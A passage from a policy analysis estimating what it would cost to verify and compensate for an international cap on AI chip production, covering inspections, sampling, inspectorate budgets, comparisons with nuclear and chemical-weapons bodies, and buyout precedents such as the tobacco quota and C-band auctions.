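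### What inspectors would have to check

An accelerator's processors, memory and packaging usually come from different plants, so inspectors could check the plants' counts against each other. Suppose packaging plants report making 100,000 Rubin accelerators. Each contains two processors and eight stacks of HBM, so the plants should have received about 200,000 working processors and 800,000 stacks. If memory makers shipped 880,000 stacks, the extra 80,000 would be enough for 10,000 undeclared accelerators. Some of these might be spares or have been lost in failed assemblies, so inspectors would have to count scrap too.

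| Place | What inspectors would check | Equipment | Time to develop and introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor factories | Wafers, sorted by chip design | Cameras, access to production records | Under 1 year |
| HBM factories | Finished stacks and their buyers | Cameras, access to production records | Under 1 year |
| Packaging plants | Finished accelerators and scrap | Cameras, tamper-evident tags | Under 1 year for inspections, 1–5 years for tags |
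| Shipments | Each change of owner or location | Chip registry | Under 1 year |
| Large data centers | A sample of installed chips | Cameras, monitored entrances | Under 2 years |

The time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumes that governments act as urgently as the United States did after the September 11 attacks. Its tables on locating chips give no staff numbers or prices. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility, but notes that enforcement becomes more expensive as the amount of computing power to be monitored shrinks.

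Packaging plants are the best place to count, because every finished accelerator passes through one. Counting at processor factories is harder, since TSMC also makes phone and PC processors. If the cap limited computing power instead of the number of chips, inspectors would also have to measure the performance of each new design.

Data center inspections would test whether the factory counts were complete. An installed chip with no registry entry would point to an undeclared factory or a false production record. If a share f of the chips at a site is unregistered, a random sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability

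1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation when 1 percent of chips are unregistered. The number is about the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 400,000, so the cost depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips or racks at only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. Sampling whole racks would be quicker than sampling individual chips but much less reliable. If an owner had put all the unregistered chips in 1 percent of the racks, inspectors who checked four racks of 72 chips, almost 300 chips in total, would have only a 4 percent chance of choosing one of those racks.

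Chips sold before the cap would need registry entries too, or owners could pass off new chips as old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Public information was enough to trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent to specific data centers. Sellers' customer records would help find many of the others.

A ban on large training runs is much harder to verify than a limit on production, because it requires checking what chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how companies use large numbers of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews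 and national intelligence. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could also help find a hidden chip factory, and they need little new technology. The technical methods need much more work, and the paper's summary lists 11 research and infrastructure problems without estimating what any would cost to solve.

### What existing inspection bodies spend

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests.

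| Body | Budget for 2026 | Part for verification | Recent workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million | €171.4 million | Over 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 locations in 2024 |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | €33.2 million | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 |
| CTBTO | Roughly $130 million | Most of the budget | Maintenance or support at over 130 stations in 2025 |

The nuclear budget comes from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and covers only regular contributions from member states. The chemical weapons figures come from an OPCW budget decision (2025), and the station count comes from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO budget figure is approximate and based on recent years.

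IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the agency's 2026 verification budget by that number gives about €12,000 per field day, or $14,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. This figure includes the costs of laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff as well as inspectors.

The IAEA is the best guide to the cost of checking inventories in countries that distrust each other. Chips are simpler to inventory than uranium because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, instead of weighing and analyzing material. But nuclear material leaves traces that laboratories can find in samples from a building, and a chip leaves none after its owner moves it. A larger budget also cannot guarantee access. According to the EU, the IAEA was unable to draw any conclusion in 2025 about nuclear material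 previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

The OPCW has more experience with commercial plants that have trade secrets to protect. Dividing its entire verification budget by its 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 per inspection, but the true cost is lower because the budget also pays for checks on chemical weapons. The industry inspections are occasional visits to selected plants, while a chip factory would need continuous monitoring, since a few unobserved weeks could be enough to make thousands of accelerators.

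The test-ban network, which has 301 installed stations, is useful for estimating the upkeep of cameras and sensors. The CTBTO has kept major equipment running beyond its planned life and warns that it cannot do so indefinitely. The network doesn't help with finding hidden chip production, because chip factories don't shake the ground thousands of miles away as nuclear explosions do.

All three bodies have had trouble getting enough money. Their 2026 budgets allowed little or no growth, even to cover inflation, and the G-77 and China's *The Agency’s Draft Budget Update for 2027* (2026) objected that the IAEA's budget would be frozen again in 2027. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections annually before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), and plans to return to that number in 2027.

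The United States and China owe about 45 percent of the IAEA's budget and increasingly pay late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. They would probably also be the main funders of a chip inspectorate, so a charge on each accelerator might be a steadier source of money than their annual contributions.

### A bottom-up estimate

The estimate below compares an inspectorate that only counts chips with one that also checks how owners use them. It uses the central case for a cap at half the baseline. Baseline revenue of $500 billion is equivalent to 4.4 million accelerators a year at $113,000 each, so manufacturers could make 2.2 million a year under the cap.

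**Factories.** The estimate rounds the number of advanced processor factories up to 20 and assumes another 15 HBM factories, 15 packaging plants and 30 server assembly plants, for a total of 80. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. With two on duty at each of the 50 chip factories and packaging plants, and one at each assembly plant, the inspectorate would need 650 people.

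If data center inspections only count chips, four inspectors visit each of the 500 largest sites twice a year, for five days each time. That takes 20,000 inspector-days a year, or 200 inspectors who each spend 100 days a year in the field. Smaller sites report to the registry and seldom receive a visit.

Small sites matter much more if inspectors also check how data centers use their chips, because a developer could connect many small sites to train one model. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and would at first give inspectors ongoing access to the chips. The estimate assumes that owners move all their chips into 2,000 monitored sites with an average of 12,500 chips each. Keeping one inspector on duty at each site at all times would require 10,000 people.

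| Inspectorate's costs | Counting chips only | Also checking use |
|---|---|---|
| **Start-up** | | |
| Registering 25 million existing chips, $10 each | $250 million | $250 million |
| Equipment for 80 factories, $5 million each | $400 million | $400 million |
| Equipment for data centers, $0.5 million or $3 million each | $250 million | $6,000 million |
| Ten secure clusters for checking workloads | none | $1,130 million |
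| Research, $100 million per problem | $200 million | $1,100 million |
| Recruitment and training, $100,000 per inspector | $85 million | $1,065 million |
| **Total start-up** | **$1.2 billion** | **$9.9 billion** |
| **Yearly** | | |
| Inspectors' pay, travel and housing, $300,000 each | $255 million | $3,195 million |
| Headquarters and analysis, the same again | $255 million | $3,195 million |
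| Registering new accelerators, $10 each | $22 million | $22 million |
| Replacing a fifth of the equipment | $130 million | $1,506 million |
| **Total per year** | **$0.7 billion** | **$7.9 billion** |

The figure of 25 million chips allows for sales since Epoch AI's count. The research cost is based on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which rates a method's feasibility as "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. At an assumed $500,000 per expert, developing such a method would cost at most $100 million. The counting-only case includes two projects, tamper-evident tags and secure chip identities, while the other case includes work on all 11 problems on Baker and colleagues' list.

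The secure clusters would let inspectors rerun part of a company's declared work to see whether the results match. Each cluster would need about 1,000 accelerators, at an assumed pre-cap price of $113,000 each. Inspectors would have to compete with everyone else for scarce chips unless governments reserved some for them.

The yearly cost of verification is about $300 for each accelerator made under the cap if inspectors only count chips, and about $3,600 if they also check how the chips are used. The yearly cost is 0.13 percent of baseline revenue in the first case and 1.6 percent in the second.

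The IAEA's costs suggest that the lower figure could be too low. Counting chips would take about 160,000 inspector-days a year, which would cost $2.3 billion at the IAEA's rate of $14,000 a day, instead of $0.7 billion. That rate is probably too high for inspectors who live near one factory and need no nuclear laboratories, but even then the cost would be less than half a percent of baseline revenue.

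### What companies would pay

Companies would have to accompany inspectors, protect their trade secrets, and sometimes stop machines. Stopping machines would be expensive in data centers. At about one kilowatt each, 25 million chips use 25 gigawatts. At roughly the price Microsoft pays IREN, that much computing power is worth $250 billion a year, or about $27 a day per chip.

A random sample of 300 chips could come from 300 different racks. If inspectors had to shut down each 72-chip rack for a day, a single visit would cost the owner almost $600,000, and a thousand visits a year would cost nearly as much as an inspectorate that only counts chips. Reading chips' identities securely while they are running would avoid most of that cost.

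A cap would make interruptions at chip factories less costly, because a plant with spare capacity could make up the lost production later. Each hour lost in a data center would cost more, because computing power would be scarcer.

| Companies' yearly costs | Counting chips only | Also checking use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to accompany inspectors, $200,000 per inspector | $170 million | $2,130 million |
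| Extra security, $0.2 million or $1 million per data center | $100 million | $2,000 million |
| Lost computing time, 0.1% or 1% | $250 million | $2,500 million |
| Changes to new accelerators, $20 or $500 each | $44 million | $1,100 million |
| **Total per year** | **$0.6 billion** | **$7.7 billion** |

All of these rates are assumptions. At mid-2026 rents, lost computing time would cost 2.4 times as much, and companies would then spend more than the inspectorate would in both cases.

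**Redesigned hardware** is the largest one-time cost. Many AI chips already have a secret digital key that can prove their identity, but the key may not withstand an attack by a government with physical access. One proposed solution is a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure, which technicians could add to existing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the full design would take two to five years. At an assumed $500 per chip, fitting it to 25 million existing chips would cost $12.5 billion. If the work took each chip out of use for a day, owners would lose another $0.7 billion.

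The table leaves out the possible theft of trade secrets, which could cost a company more than everything else combined. TSMC's manufacturing methods and AI developers' code are valuable to the countries that would supply inspectors. As a precaution, inspectors who see code could be required to live on site, with limited contact with their home country for a time. Companies might still refuse to cooperate unless governments promised to compensate them for any leaks.

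### The low and high totals

| Governments and companies together | Low: counting chips only | High: also checking use |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $1.2 billion | $23 billion |
| Yearly | $1.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Yearly, per accelerator made under the cap | $550 | $7,100 |
| Yearly, as a share of baseline chip revenue | 0.25% | 3.1% |

The two totals differ because only the high one assumes that inspectors have to verify what the chips are doing. A cap on production does not require this, so governments that wanted only a cap could choose the cheaper system. The high yearly total is close to the Astral Codex Ten essay's guess of "a few percent."

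Most of these costs would stay the same however many accelerators the cap allowed, because the factories and existing data centers would still need monitoring. With a cap at 90 percent of baseline, the low total would fall from $550 to about $320 per accelerator, mainly because the cost would be spread over more accelerators.

Governments would have to pay most of the start-up costs before a levy or auction raised any money. They might also need years to agree on inspection rules. The IAEA's standard nuclear inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A similar delay for chips would leave the cap unverified while manufacturers continued to add millions of accelerators that inspectors would later have to find.

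## What compensation would cost

Compensation is the only cost large enough to use up the revenue from a cap. Companies would have spent money on factories, data centers and components that the cap made useless. Repaying only that money would be a one-time cost of perhaps $43 billion to $220 billion. Making up for lost profits and taxes as well would bring the bill to roughly $160 billion to $190 billion a year, about as much as the central estimate of net revenue, $182 billion. The law would probably require governments to pay little of this, but they might have to pay much more to win over those who could block the cap.

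These figures are for the first year of a cap that halves output, at late-2026 sales rates.

### Who could claim

In the central case, Nvidia and other chip designers earn about $304 billion a year before the cap, after fixed costs and a normal return. The cap alone would raise that to $454 billion, but the levy takes $227 billion, leaving them $77 billion worse off. In the low-revenue case, the cap itself costs them $18 billion, and the levy brings their total loss to $79 billion. In the high-revenue case, they lose $122 billion because the levy takes a larger share.

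**TSMC and the HBM makers** would lose about half of their profit from accelerators, or $26 billion to $52 billion a year, if their prices didn't change. The memory makers could lose more on ordinary memory, since a 10 percent fall in its price would cost the industry about $70 billion a year at current sales. The totals exclude that loss because buyers of phones, PCs and servers would gain the same amount, and because the makers would have trouble proving that the cap had caused the fall.

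**Holders of supply contracts.** Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, but its losses under a cap would be far smaller. It could still use many of the components, and it told investors that it can cancel or change some agreements before placing firm orders, possibly at extra cost. Most of the commitments are also short-term. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists $279 billion outstanding in July, of which $92 billion was due by January 2027, $175 billion in the next two fiscal years and only $12 billion after that. Announcing a cap two years ahead would therefore make claims much smaller, but it would also give buyers time to stockpile chips.

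The memory makers' claims overlap with Nvidia's. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments are mainly long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia bears the loss if it has to pay for memory it can't use, and the memory maker bears it if the cap releases Nvidia from the contract. It is the same loss in both cases, so governments should pay for it only once.

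SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and would be worth roughly $158 billion a year at the third-quarter sales rate. HBM provides at most a quarter of the company's revenue. If the agreements have the same mix, they include at most about $40 billion a year of HBM, and halving HBM sales would affect at most about $20 billion of that. SK Hynix also holds customers' deposits, which it might have to return if the contracts excuse customers when a new law prevents them from using what they ordered.

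**Owners of half-built factories and data centers.** TSMC has perhaps two years of investment under construction at any time, or about $124 billion at its 2026 rate. Smaller suppliers are expanding too. Nvidia has signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more capacity to make substrates, the small boards that chips sit on.

Data centers involve larger sums. On its August earnings call, Nvidia put capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Buildings and power systems make up about a fifth of the cost of an AI data center, which would be about $160 billion of the 2026 spending. If half of those buildings had no chips, $80 billion of buildings and power systems would stand idle.

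Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's planned site in Ohio. The guarantees take effect only as each phase is finished, starting in fiscal 2029. If a cap stopped construction before then, most of the loss would fall on the developer and its lenders.

**Producing states.** In the central case, chip designers' lost sales would cost governments $32 billion a year in tax, and TSMC and the HBM makers might pay $7 billion less on top of that. For comparison, Nvidia's income tax came to $23.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. SK Hynix's pre-tax profit for the third quarter exceeded its net profit by 10.9 trillion won, according to 董, which suggests a tax bill of about $8 billion.

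Exports would fall by more. A cap that halved AI chip production would cut HBM sales by $20 billion to $40 billion a year, mostly from South Korea, and TSMC's sales by $23 billion to $47 billion. These sums shouldn't be added to the other claims, because they are largely profits and taxes already counted and costs that companies would no longer pay. Lost wages would be a separate claim, which nobody has estimated.

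### The stranded costs

| One-time stranded costs | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contracts, including memory factories | $20 billion | $78 billion |
| TSMC factories under construction | $15 billion | $62 billion |
| Data centers without chips | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| **Total** | **$43 billion** | **$220 billion** |

The contract estimate assumes that half of Nvidia's $390 billion, or $195 billion, is for components it could no longer use. That may be too high, since Nvidia had probably not yet contracted for everything it planned to buy. Memory makers earn operating margins of 60 to 80 percent, so at most about 40 percent of the $195 billion is cost. The low figure assumes that the memory makers avoid most of this cost or recover it by making ordinary memory.

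The estimate for TSMC assumes that a quarter to a half of its current construction is for accelerators. The low figure assumes that other chips fill half of that capacity, and the high figure assumes that all of it stands empty. For data centers, the low figure is the cost of waiting a year for chips, at a 10 percent return on $80 billion, and the high figure is the full value of the buildings.

Governments would need a cut-off date for claims. Otherwise companies could start new buildings after the announcement and claim compensation for them. SK Hynix plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, so a one-year delay could considerably increase the cost.

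### What the law might require

American courts have rarely treated the loss of future profits as a taking of property that the government must pay for. During the First World War, a company called Omnia was in a position much like that of a company with a chip supply contract. It had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steel maker's entire output for the year. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

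When the 2025 license rule stopped Nvidia's H20 exports, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer sell, and absorbed the cost itself.

A factory owner would have a better case for compensation than a contract holder, particularly if a government had encouraged the investment. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the closure of the country's nuclear plants but required compensation for some investments owners had made in reliance on an earlier law and for some generating rights they could no longer use. The government settled with the owners for about €2.4 billion in 2021. TSMC and SK Hynix could make a similar argument about plants that governments subsidized.

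Foreign investors could also bring claims under trade and investment treaties. Under the agreement between the United States and South Korea, nondiscriminatory rules to protect public welfare amount to expropriation only in rare circumstances. A cap that favored one country's companies would be harder to defend.

So the legal minimum could be close to zero and is unlikely to be much above the stranded costs. But a global cap needs the consent of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and each could refuse even if its companies' legal claims were weak. It also needs China, which would have more reason to ask for a share of the permits than for compensation for lost profits.

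### Whether the rent can pay for lost profits

In the earlier example of a monopolist whose chips cost 20 each to make, the cap cuts profit from 1,600 to 1,200. A fixed charge per chip can raise at most 800 without reducing output further, which would leave the seller with 400. The seller would then have lost 1,200 in total, 400 more than the government collected.

Changing the levy doesn't change the shortfall of 400, because every extra dollar the government collects is another dollar the seller loses. Before the cap, the monopolist had already chosen the price and quantity that maximized its profit, so any cap that forces it to sell less must reduce that profit. In this example, profit before the levy falls from 1,600 to 1,200, and the levy only divides the 1,200 between the government and the seller.

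Buyers also lose, because the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they actually pay falls from 800 to 200. If the government compensated both them and the seller, it would be 1,000 short.

The outcome is better when sellers have been competing, because competition keeps their combined profit below the maximum. A cap then cuts output in the way a cartel would, and total profit can rise. For a halving, it rises only if the elasticity is below about 1.24, the same limit as for total rent. With production costs at 25 percent of the old price, sellers' profit before the cap is 0.75 of the old revenue. Afterward it is

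0.5 × 2^(1/ε) − 0.125

again as a share of the old revenue, which is at least 0.75 only if 2^(1/ε) is 1.75 or more. At a higher elasticity, the levy can't raise enough to restore the sellers' profits, whatever the rate.

A milder cap barely changes this limit, which is about 1.32 if output falls by only 10 percent. At its profit-maximizing price, a monopolist with a 75 percent margin would face an elasticity of 1.33, just above the limit. Full compensation is therefore affordable only if the industry as a whole currently charges less than a monopolist would. It probably does, since the first-year estimates of ε run from 0.5 to 1.0.

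Uncapped hardware makes the test harder to pass. If it replaces a tenth of the missing computing power, the elasticity limit for a halving falls from 1.24 to 1.07. At the central elasticity of 1.2, designers' total rent would be $26 billion a year below the baseline after three years. Governments might therefore be able to compensate the designers at first but not a few years later.

Compensation is easier if the seller was rationing chips before the cap, charging less than buyers would have paid. Suppose the monopolist in the example charged 45 each for its 40 chips when buyers would have paid 60. Its profit was 1,000 before the cap, and the cap lets it earn 1,200. A levy of 800 leaves it with 400, which is 600 less than before the cap. The government could use the levy to compensate it fully and keep the remaining 200.

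The 200 comes from buyers who used to get chips cheaply. Compensation based on the seller's past profit leaves out the part of the rent that these buyers received. If demand for accelerators exceeded supply by 18 percent before the cap, as Nvidia's August comments implied, the limit on ε would rise from 1.24 to about 1.53, assuming no uncapped hardware. In the central case, the designers would keep about $305 billion after the levy, roughly what they earned before, so they would need no compensation, but the cloud companies would demand it.

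### What governments have paid before

For about 65 years, the US government used quotas to limit tobacco sales and supported the price. When Congress ended the system in 2004, it granted about $9.6 billion to the people who had benefited from it. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach, 2005) reports that quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and active growers received $3 a pound. About 359,000 of the 416,000 owners were landlords who no longer grew tobacco themselves.

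A charge on cigarette makers and other tobacco companies paid for the buyout, at about $1 billion a year or 5 cents a pack. Owners received the full amount over ten years, and at a 5 percent interest rate, ten yearly payments of 70 cents a pound are worth about $5.40 as a lump sum at the start. Earlier bills had offered $8 and $4 a pound, at a total cost of roughly $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

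Congress gave nothing to tobacco-growing communities. The law also ended about $2.6 billion in payments that cigarette makers still owed under an earlier agreement. Pennsylvania and Maryland lost their share of that money and got nothing in return, because their growers had left the quota system years before.

Public health groups had backed the buyout hoping Congress would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Congress dropped the FDA provision and kept the payments. Supporters of a chip cap could avoid the same outcome by making compensation conditional on the cap taking effect.

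The buyout is most useful as a model for calculating claims. Officials multiplied a fixed rate by a quantity from a past year, so farmers didn't have to prove what their future profits would have been.

**The C-band auction.** Satellite companies deliver television programs over a range of radio frequencies called the C-band. In 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission ordered them to vacate part of it for mobile networks. The FCC offered $9.7 billion to those that finished early, divided according to how much each was expected to contribute to the move. *Accelerated relocation payment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists $4.9 billion for Intelsat and $4.0 billion for SES. The companies could also recover the cost of moving, estimated at up to $5.2 billion.

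SpaceNews reported that the FCC's offer would have lapsed unless companies due to receive at least 80 percent of the money accepted it. Either Intelsat or SES could therefore have blocked the early move alone, which gave both considerable bargaining power. Taiwan and South Korea would be in a similar position under a chip cap.

The auction grossed $80.9 billion, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing*, so the early-move payments equaled 12 percent of the bids. The winning bidders had to make these payments on top of their bids, so they presumably bid less. Twelve percent of gross receipts from a chip cap would be about $27 billion a year in the central case.

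Three small satellite operators received nothing. Each had one satellite able to serve the United States, but the D.C. Circuit (2020) noted that they provided "little to no service" there. The court rejected their challenge, according to Inside Towers' *Appeals Court Rejects Satco's C-Band Arguments*. Cable companies also complained that the optional lump sums left out some of their costs (Next TV, *Court Won't Block FCC C-Band Payment Deadline*).

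The FCC repeated the method in July 2026 for another part of the band, offering $6.3 billion in incentives. SES is due to receive 89 percent of that, about $5.6 billion, and its shares rose 6.6 percent on the news, Marchandon reported for Reuters. The rise suggests the offer was better than investors had expected. SES will get the money only if it clears the frequencies on time (SES 2026).

The new order also keeps a "closed universe" of ground stations that qualify as existing users, so nobody can set up a station now in order to claim compensation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026). In the earlier auction, mobile companies had to make all the relocation payments before they could use their new frequencies, according to the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026). A permit auction could work the same way, with winning bidders paying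 the claimants directly.

In 2020, Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. It promised €4.35 billion to the two main companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. The European Commission accepted RWE's sum because it estimated that the company's lost profits and extra mine-restoration costs would be higher. LEAG's money was mostly for restoring mines and supporting workers. LEAG was to receive the last €550 million or so only if its plants would still have been profitable without the phase-out.

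Owners of German plants that burn hard coal had to compete for compensation. In the first auction, the government accepted the cheapest offers to close, adjusted for emissions, and paid €317 million for 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. One of the winners was Moorburg, a plant in Hamburg that opened in 2015 and had cost about €3 billion. The auction's maximum price limited its owner's compensation to about €264 million. Owners get nothing for plants that the government later orders to close.

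The German government promised coal regions up to €40 billion for new infrastructure, research and other projects, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies. If Taiwan and South Korea bargained as successfully for their chip-making regions, a budget based only on company losses would be far too small.

An auction like Germany's could reduce the cost of closing chip factories, because owners with other uses for a plant would accept less compensation. It would work poorly for advanced packaging, because TSMC dominates it.

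### Revenue and costs together

The next table spreads the stranded costs over five years without interest. The low column combines the lowest revenue with the highest costs, and the high column does the opposite. The central column uses the midpoint of each compensation range and the more expensive form of verification, which costs about $16 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars, first year of a halving | Low | Central | High |
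|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | 46 | 182 | 567 |
| Verification, including companies' costs | −16 | −16 | −1 |
| Stranded costs, one-fifth of the total | −44 | −26 | −9 |
| **Left after narrow compensation** | **−14** | **140** | **557** |
| Chip designers' lost profits | −79 | −77 | −122 |
| TSMC's and HBM makers' lost profits | −52 | −39 | −26 |
| Tax still lost by producing states | −14 | −19 | −16 |
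| **Left after full compensation** | **−159** | **5** | **393** |

The tax row is smaller than the states' full claim because companies would pay tax on their compensation. The calculation uses a tax rate of 17 percent, close to the 18 to 19 percent that SES expected to pay on its C-band money.

Narrow compensation would cost well under the central revenue estimate. Full compensation would use nearly all of it, and the remaining $5 billion is far smaller than the errors in the estimate. Setting up the more expensive verification system would cost another $23 billion upfront, which would turn the surplus into a deficit.

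A higher capture rate would hardly improve the full-compensation result, because the designers' claim would grow as fast as the revenue. Elasticity affects the result much more.

Neither form of compensation covers the higher chip prices that cloud companies and AI developers would pay. In the central case, they would pay an extra $337 billion a year for half as many chips. Governments could give them some free permits, but refunding the whole increase would cost more than the levy raises.

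The base year could matter as much as any of these choices. If the cap allowed half of baseline output in fiscal 2028, when Nvidia expects much higher sales, the designers would keep about $363 billion after the levy. That is $123 billion less than the profits they could have expected that year without a cap, but they would have lost nothing relative to their late-2026 profits of $304 billion. Nvidia would argue for using the forecast, while a government following the tobacco example would use the earlier year.
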